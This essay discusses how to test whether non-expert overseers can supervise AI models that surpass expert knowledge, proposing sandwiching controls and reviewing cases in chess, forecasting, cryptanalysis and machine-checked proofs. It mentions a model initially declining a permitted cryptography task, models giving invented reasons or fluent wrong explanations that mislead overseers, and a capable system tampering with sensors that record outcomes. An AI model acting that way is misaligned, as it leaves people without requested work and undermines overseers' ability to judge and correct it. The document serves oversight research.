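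New programming languages raise the same difficulty. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares ways of teaching models languages for which they have seen almost no code. Further pretraining on whole files worked better than fine-tuning on pairs of descriptions and programs, which worked better than putting examples in the prompt. Further pretraining did better partly because it can use the language's documentation, which is expert text. For a control, researchers would have to leave out the documentation and train the model on programs and the results of running them.

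Researchers who invent a world decide what is written about it. They can train one model on a textbook and another only on observations, and be sure that neither model's earlier training covered the subject. Since a program generates the world, they also know the right answer to every question. Several studies, including those by Abreu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues, have tested models on invented facts, but they didn't ask people to oversee the models.

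### The control from start to finish

None of the filtering or historical-model projects described above has run the full control, nor have the sandwiching and weak-to-strong studies. A practical first attempt would use an invented branch of medicine.

The researchers invent 300 drugs and write a program that calculates the bleeding risk of every pair, based on the dose and the patient's age. Each question describes a patient who already takes one drug and asks which of four others would be safest to add. Random guessing scores 25%.

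The researchers make two copies of an existing model and continue pretraining each one differently. They train the text model on textbooks, leaflets and exam papers that they wrote from the program's rules. They train the records model on millions of simulated patient records, which contain no statements of the rules. Both models also train on the same forum posts by imaginary patients, some of which contain mistakes, so that each has human errors to imitate.

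**Matched competence.** The researchers save many versions of each model during training. They fine-tune a copy of each version on correct answers, test it on new questions and then discard it. The copy's score shows what that version can do under expert supervision. The researchers then pick one saved version of each model so that the two scores match, say at 90%. Around 1,700 test questions per model would give the comparison a margin of error of two percentage points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large difference.

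The two models can also have equal total scores but different strengths. The text model may do best on drugs that have their own chapter, and the records model on pairs that patients often take together. The researchers should also match the scores within each type of question, and drop any type where they cannot.

The overseers are 310 people with no medical training. Each person gets 12 questions with each of the two models, in random order, without knowing which model is which. For every question, the person holds three separate conversations with the model, asks whatever seems useful, and rates each final answer from 0 to 100 for trustworthiness. A short lesson beforehand teaches the overseers to look for contradictions, but they never learn whether an answer was right.

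In the real condition, the software submits the answer that the person trusted most. In the placebo condition, it chooses among the same three answers using ratings from a different question, so the choice is random. The researchers can repeat the shuffle many times and average the results. This requires no new conversations, since both conditions use the same ones. The placebo condition also keeps the person's questions, and the team can measure their effect separately by letting each model answer three times on its own.

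The program that generated the world scores the submitted answers. Asking 3,720 questions per model is about enough to measure the difference between the two gains to within three points. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, which would widen this margin, but using the same conversations in both conditions would narrow it.

The table shows five possible results. All the numbers are invented, and both models score 90% under expert supervision.

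| Text model, placebo → real | Records model, placebo → real | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 66 → 78 | 65 → 77 | The method worked equally well without expert text, so premise 2 is false for this method and subject |
| 66 → 78 | 50 → 52 | People could judge the answers only when expert text lay behind them, so premise 2 is true here |
| 66 → 78 | 48 → 60 | People's judgement helped equally, but the records model used less of what it knew |
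| 78 → 79 | 52 → 53 | People's judgement added almost nothing, and the text model's high score came from its training |
| 66 → 70 | 64 → 76 | Expert text made the wrong answers harder to recognise |

The second result would need a follow-up. The records model might have given accurate reasons that laypeople could not follow, or it might have invented reasons because it could not put what it had learned into words. The researchers know the rules, so they can read the conversations and see which happened. Clearer explanations might solve the first problem. Invented reasons are more serious, because skilful questioning cannot help if the model's stated reasons have nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

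In the story debates, arguments seemed to help the wrong side, which suggests how the last result could happen. A text model was trained on fluent explanations of every rule, so it might explain a wrong answer just as fluently. The records model might just contradict itself, which an overseer can notice.

One objection to the first result is that the invented rules were too simple. If the risks of two drugs just add up, the records model can state what it found in one sentence, and its knowledge is hardly different from a textbook's. The researchers could test this objection by repeating the experiment with rules that combine more and more factors. If the gain shrinks at the same rate for both models, complexity is the obstacle and the source of the knowledge makes no difference. If it shrinks faster for the records model, expert text matters most for the knowledge that is hardest to explain,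 which is also the kind that a system that surpasses every expert seems likely to have.

The textbooks in this design help less than real ones, because nobody has spent decades improving them for beginners. A small difference between the two models could therefore underestimate what expert text contributes in real medicine. The design would also work with a filtered model and real hospital records, but matching competence would be much harder, and the answer key would again depend on what doctors know.

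## Tasks whose answers no expert had written

Cotra expects a supervision method that works in several domains, for overseers of varying ability and without built-in expertise, to keep working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best doctors to slightly better. But for a model trained on text, the source of the knowledge changes at that point. While the model is worse than the best doctors, one of them may have written down whatever it needs. Once it is better, it knows some things that none of them has written down, unless it is better only because the doctors' separate errors cancel out. A chess program that learns by playing against itself does not go through this change, because its training data are its own games both before and after it beats the world champion. Cotra's argument is therefore stronger for systems that never relied on experts than for language models.

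The change is also gradual, which makes it easy to miss. Suppose overseers reach the right answer 90% of the time when the model draws on written knowledge, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If 5% of the questions need unwritten knowledge, the overall score is 88.5%, and if half do, it is 75%. A team tracking only the overall score would see almost no decline just after the model passed the experts, and might take this as support for Cotra's view.

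A fairer test uses two sets of questions on which the model alone is equally accurate, say 80%. Most experts can answer the questions in the first set but get those in the second wrong. If overseers improve on the model's answers by five points in both sets, the result favours Cotra. If they add five points only in the first set, it favours the reply. But the test needs someone other than these experts to score the questions they got wrong.

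### Why Cotra left out AlphaGo Zero

The rules of Go decide who wins, which seems to solve this problem but is also why Cotra excluded AlphaGo Zero from the proposal. Nobody has to judge the program's moves. With enough training, the record of wins and losses brings out everything it can do, so there is no further ability for overseers to draw out.

In tasks such as board games, models have surpassed experts without learning from them, but an automatic score has usually taken the place of an overseer, so these tasks don't test one. Tasks that people have to judge, such as giving medical advice, do need an overseer. But models have mostly learned these tasks from what experts wrote, so they test the overseer only on written knowledge.

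The dilemma has exceptions. The DINO image models learned from a score that a program computes from unlabelled photographs. That score has nothing to do with naming objects, so Burns and colleagues still needed AlexNet's labels to get object names from the models. A model trained to predict the next entry in hospital records would be similar. A program would score its predictions against the records automatically, but the records contain no score for advice on whether a patient should take a drug. Oversight remains necessary whenever the automatic score covers one task and people want help with another.

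Researchers can also hide the score. For example, they could ask overseers to judge a chess program's moves before anyone looks up the result of the game. But the program already plays at full strength, so overseers who accept every move will do very well. The researchers would have to weaken the program's advice to give overseers mistakes to find. A comment under *Artificial Sandwiching* suggests training a second program to lose in ways that a weak player would not notice, and mixing in some of its moves.

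### Candidate tasks

Four kinds of task come closer to what is needed. In each of them, expert text can still influence the result.

| Task | What settles the answer | What the overseer does | How expert text still gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go positions | A strong engine, or the end of the game | Chooses between moves that the model recommends and explains | The model learned to explain moves from chess books |
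| Forecasts | The event | Questions the model, then states a probability | Analysts published their opinions before the knowledge cutoff |
| Unpublished experiments | The measured result | Decides which of two possible results is the real one | Earlier papers may make the result predictable |
| Questions with no known answer | Nothing, although a contradiction proves an error | Asks related questions whose answers have to fit together | Experts mostly agree in print, so the model's answers may agree too |

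### Chess ideas that no player had taught

Cotra suggested in 2021 that tools for inspecting a model's internals might let professional Go players learn from AlphaGo Zero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with its chess-playing successor, AlphaZero. They searched the program's internal activity for directions that correspond to plans lasting several moves. They kept a plan only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another program could learn it from examples.

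Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then each solved 12 or 16 puzzles that illustrated these plans, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and solved an equal number of new ones. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated the bishop, because the advanced pawn would make a queen sacrifice work later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever.

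All four players improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Their individual percentages imply that, as a group, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 52 (46%) afterwards. The margin of error on that difference is about 18 points, even if every answer was independent. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the gain.

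The result suggests that people can learn things nobody had written down, even without an explanation in words, which gives Cotra some support. But the learners were among the best players in the world, and Schut and colleagues chose them partly because they might be just capable of understanding AlphaZero's ideas. A beginner who saw the same lines of moves would probably learn much less.

A test of oversight would also need different scoring. A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played another, which counted as a mistake. If AlphaZero were both the adviser and the answer key, an overseer who trusted it completely would get a perfect score. A different, stronger engine should grade the answers.

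### Letting events and experiments decide

Events settle forecasts without any expert, so a model that only predicts what experts believe loses marks whenever they turn out to be wrong.

A sandwiching experiment needs a benchmark for how well the model could perform, and real outcomes can also provide one. In Cotra's stock-picking example, researchers would train one model on feedback from hedge-fund analysts and another on which stocks rose over the following year. The second model would show how well such a system could do, even if no analyst could pick stocks that well.

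Comparing overseers by their forecasts takes many questions, because luck has a large effect on each one. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one overseer always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected scores differ by only (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, but on any single question the less accurate overseer scores better if the event doesn't happen. It takes about 320 independent questions to make the margin of error as small as the difference.

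The model may also take its probability from forecasts that analysts published before its knowledge cutoff. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the published consensus and separately examining the questions on which the model's answer differs from it. If overseers can tell which of these differing answers to trust, they are doing more than retrieving expert opinion.

Cotra doubts that outcomes will remain a safe guide indefinitely, because a system much more capable than people might tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them. Outcomes are still useful for testing a method of oversight now.

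Researchers could also use experiments whose results nobody has published yet, since no document would contain the answer. They could give a lay overseer two summaries of a study, one with the real result and one with the opposite result, and let the overseer question a model before choosing between them.

Expert text can still be enough for a model to find an answer that no expert had written. The small model that Luo, Sun and Love trained only on neuroscience text matched experts at predicting the results of experiments. New results often follow patterns in the older literature, so predicting one does not necessarily require knowledge that experts have never written down. Colleagues may also have described a result in a conference talk or an early draft before it was published.

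The researchers could ask specialists to predict the results before they are known. If the specialists are right about 130 of 200 experiments, a model that imitates them will do badly on the other 70, which are the most informative questions for comparing overseers. But with only 70 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Surprising results are also more likely to be flukes, so the researchers should use experiments that another laboratory has repeated.

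### Contradictions when nobody knows the truth

For some questions, no event or experiment will provide the answer in time. Overseers can still prove that a model has made a mistake if two of its answers can't both be right. A chess position keeps its value if someone flips the board from top to bottom and swaps the colours, so a program that rates the two versions differently is wrong about at least one. Similarly, a drug can't be more likely to win approval by 2028 than by 2030.

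Such a check can even put a lower limit on the size of the error. Suppose a model gives a drug a 60% chance of approval and, in a separate conversation, a 55% chance of rejection. These add up to 115%, but the true probabilities must add up to 100%. An overseer who knows no pharmacology can therefore work out that the two errors total at least 15 percentage points, and that at least one answer is off by 7.5 points or more.

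The participants in the 2022 experiment used a looser form of this method. It works regardless of where the knowledge came from, which supports Cotra's argument.

However, consistency is weak evidence that a model's answers are correct. A model that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance will always pass the approval test, even if it knows nothing. A model with a false but coherent theory of a drug will also pass. The method also becomes less useful if a smaller share of the model's errors produce contradictions, and measuring that share requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers could measure it on tasks with hidden answers, then check whether it is lower on questions that experts get wrong.

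### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Researchers could try these ideas on discoveries that models now make. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. The US standards body NIST was considering it as protection against future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours of work.

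HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of this grid could halve the number of bits of security, but nobody had shown how to find such a symmetry. Claude identified one that an attacker can find. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain that an existing algorithm by Ducas finds it and that van Gent and Pulles' method then recovers the secret key from it.

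Experts had written most of the method but not the answer. No document stated the attack, so there was none to remove from Claude's reading, but removing the work of Ducas and of van Gent and Pulles would probably have prevented the discovery. Claude also began with an extensive literature review. Premise 3 holds for the missing step, but not for most of the knowledge around it.

Non-experts could judge part of the result immediately. The attack recovers a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, within a few hours on one server. Anyone can generate a key, keep the secret part hidden and see whether the program finds it. The Anthropic researcher who worked with Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and didn't need to be one for this test.

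A layperson can't test the claims about the larger versions by running the program. For HAWK-512, Straznickas and Weis calculate that the number of operations needed for an attack falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out, so a layperson has to trust the calculation. Experts were useful here, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked the HAWK team for helping to verify the result.

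Claude's other attack was harder to judge. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and its standard 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds. Claude made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack requires someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Claude found the improvement in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers who were not cryptographers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

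They managed this by spending several hundred hours learning cryptography, which would break a sandwiching experiment's rule against reading what experts have written. The case shows that capable people can check such a result after gaining much of the missing expertise, but it doesn't show that they could have checked it as laypeople.

The researchers obtained the attack in a way closer to what Cotra had in mind. At first, Claude declined to pursue the problem because "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher urged it to look for new ideas, suggested the seven-round version, and later sent three more messages of encouragement. None of these messages contained cryptographic insight, yet Claude found the main idea within days. Claude's reluctance probably came from expert text, since cryptographers have written for decades about how well AES resists attack.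 If so, Claude learned the techniques it needed for the discovery from expert writing, but that writing also made the discovery harder to elicit.

### OpenAI's results on multiplication and Fourier transforms

Expert opinion was also misleading in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released model-written papers on hundreds of open problems. Two of the results reduce the number of steps needed to multiply large whole numbers and to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The best methods known before took about n log n steps for both, or roughly 20 million for a signal of a million samples. Cook (2026) notes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the improvement is very theoretical. But Harvey (2026) reports in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible for multiplication.

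An overseer who had asked an earlier model twenty times whether anyone could beat n log n would probably have got the answer "no" nearly every time. Accepting the most common answer works well when experts agree in print and are right, but here it would have led the overseer to reject a true discovery. Expert text can therefore make an overseer's judgment worse on questions like this one.

The multiplication algorithm nevertheless builds directly on one that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021. Harvey is one of the few people who fully understand the older algorithm, and so was unusually well placed to judge the new one. Harvey tried to read the papers, gave up, then asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to explain the main one and kept asking questions until parts of it made sense. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small fraction of the paper but considered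 the result plausible.

An expert was now doing what participants in a sandwiching experiment do. Harvey's verdict also rested partly on the assumption that thousands of other model conversations had found no error. A layperson could have gathered the same opinions from models but could not have recognised which parts of the explanation matched the 2021 algorithm. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people have not yet really encountered the problem of overseeing smarter systems, because they can still understand a model's work by reviewing it directly. Direct review was no longer enough, at least for the paper Harvey assessed.

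On 24 November OpenAI went further and proved that, in the standard theoretical model, a Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) steps. For a million samples, this replaces the factor of 20 with about 4.5. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) traces the ideas behind the proof to human research going back to the 1970s, OpenAI's preprints from that autumn, online contributors, and a companion paper that OpenAI released at the same time.

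Models had therefore written some of the text behind this result only weeks earlier. This matters for premise 3 because a system that surpasses every expert may draw on thousands of pages of knowledge that no expert has written down or fully understood. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) treats human understanding of the October papers as still to come. Such text could help the next model but not a layperson, because nobody has yet turned it into a textbook-style explanation.

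### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

The November result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a small program check every step of an argument. Within a day, before any specialist had published a review, a blogger had rebuilt the proof on a home computer in about four hours. This took skill with the software but no judgement about Fourier transforms. In the same month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

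Checking a formal proof with a program is an excellent way to establish a theorem, but we learn little about lay oversight from it, because the program does the overseer's work. A person who understands nothing and accepts whatever passes the check will be right about the formal theorem almost every time, so their success is not evidence of good judgement or a good method of questioning. The approach also doesn't help with questions that nobody can state as a formal theorem, such as whether a drug is safe.

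People still have to check whether the formal theorem means what it should. A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing, for example if a definition excludes all the difficult cases without anyone noticing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the October results had complete Lean proofs, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Harvey would also want an expert to check the statement and definitions of any Lean proof of the multiplication result.

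Researchers could turn this remaining step into a test of oversight. They would take correct formal statements, alter half of them so they no longer match the original problems, and ask laypeople to find the altered ones with a model's help. The researchers would know the answers because they made the changes. Expert text would still help the model, since manuals and examples explain how to read Lean, but the mathematics could be entirely new.

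Another test could use the results without Lean proofs, with laypeople predicting which papers will turn out to contain errors. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, out of 372 results. An overseer who accepted everything would have been right about 95% of the time. To learn anything, the researchers would have to use equal numbers of sound and flawed proofs, which would leave them with only 34 in total, or collect flawed proofs from several releases.

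### Verdicts first, answers later

All of these tasks allow laypeople to give their verdicts before anyone knows the answer. The researchers gather a model's unsettled claims, such as forecasts, predicted results, proofs and attacks on ciphers. They save a copy of the model and cut off its access to the web. Lay overseers question the model about each claim and state how likely the claim is to be true. Specialists give their own probabilities on the same day without seeing the laypeople's. The researchers then seal all the verdicts until experts or events settle the claims.

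The specialists' early probabilities show which claims were beyond expert knowledge at the time. If most specialists doubted a claim that later proved true, and laypeople had good reason to accept it, the method worked slightly beyond the ability of the best humans. Cotra expects this step to be safe. The always-accept and random-feedback conditions are still needed, because overseers who trust the model completely will also accept true claims that specialists doubt.

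OpenAI's experience with First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics, shows that parts of this design are practical. The people who set the problems had already solved them, although at least two had been open for years before they were solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether an attempted proof is correct without expert review. If the setters kept their solutions private, laypeople could judge the attempts first and the setters could mark them later. Some experts would be able to solve the problems, but no published text would contain the solutions.

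Delayed scoring also has a weakness, because the claims experts settle quickly are likely to be the easy ones. Suppose experts settle 200 of 300 claims within a year, and the overseers were right about 160 of them. The overseers' score on the settled claims is 80%, but their score on all 300 could end up anywhere between 53% and 87%, depending on how the other 100 turn out. Researchers should therefore fix the deadline in advance and report the unsettled claims as well.

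For claims that remain unsettled, researchers could use another of Cotra's suggestions and give laypeople and experts the same tools and assistance. If a method makes the overseer's expertise unnecessary, both groups should get equally good work from the model. Agreement is only weak evidence, since the model may have misled both groups.

Experts may also ask models for help when they decide whether a claim is correct, as Harvey did. If they use the model under test, or another that was trained on the same text, their verdict may repeat that model's mistakes. Researchers should record what help each expert had, and prefer tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running an attack against a hidden key.

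Each claim can serve this purpose only for a while. The HAWK attack was new in July 2026, but Anthropic published the method, and other people have since explained it. Models trained on that text can retrieve the answer. A team testing a newer model therefore needs new claims, or answers it has kept private.

Researchers could also take a model saved before the attack became public and train a copy of it on the papers and explanations that followed. Laypeople and experts would then ask both versions how secure HAWK-512 is. The original would have to work out the weakness, while the copy could repeat what people had written about it. If experts could get the right answer from both versions but laypeople could get it only from the copy, the laypeople's success would have depended on the written explanations.
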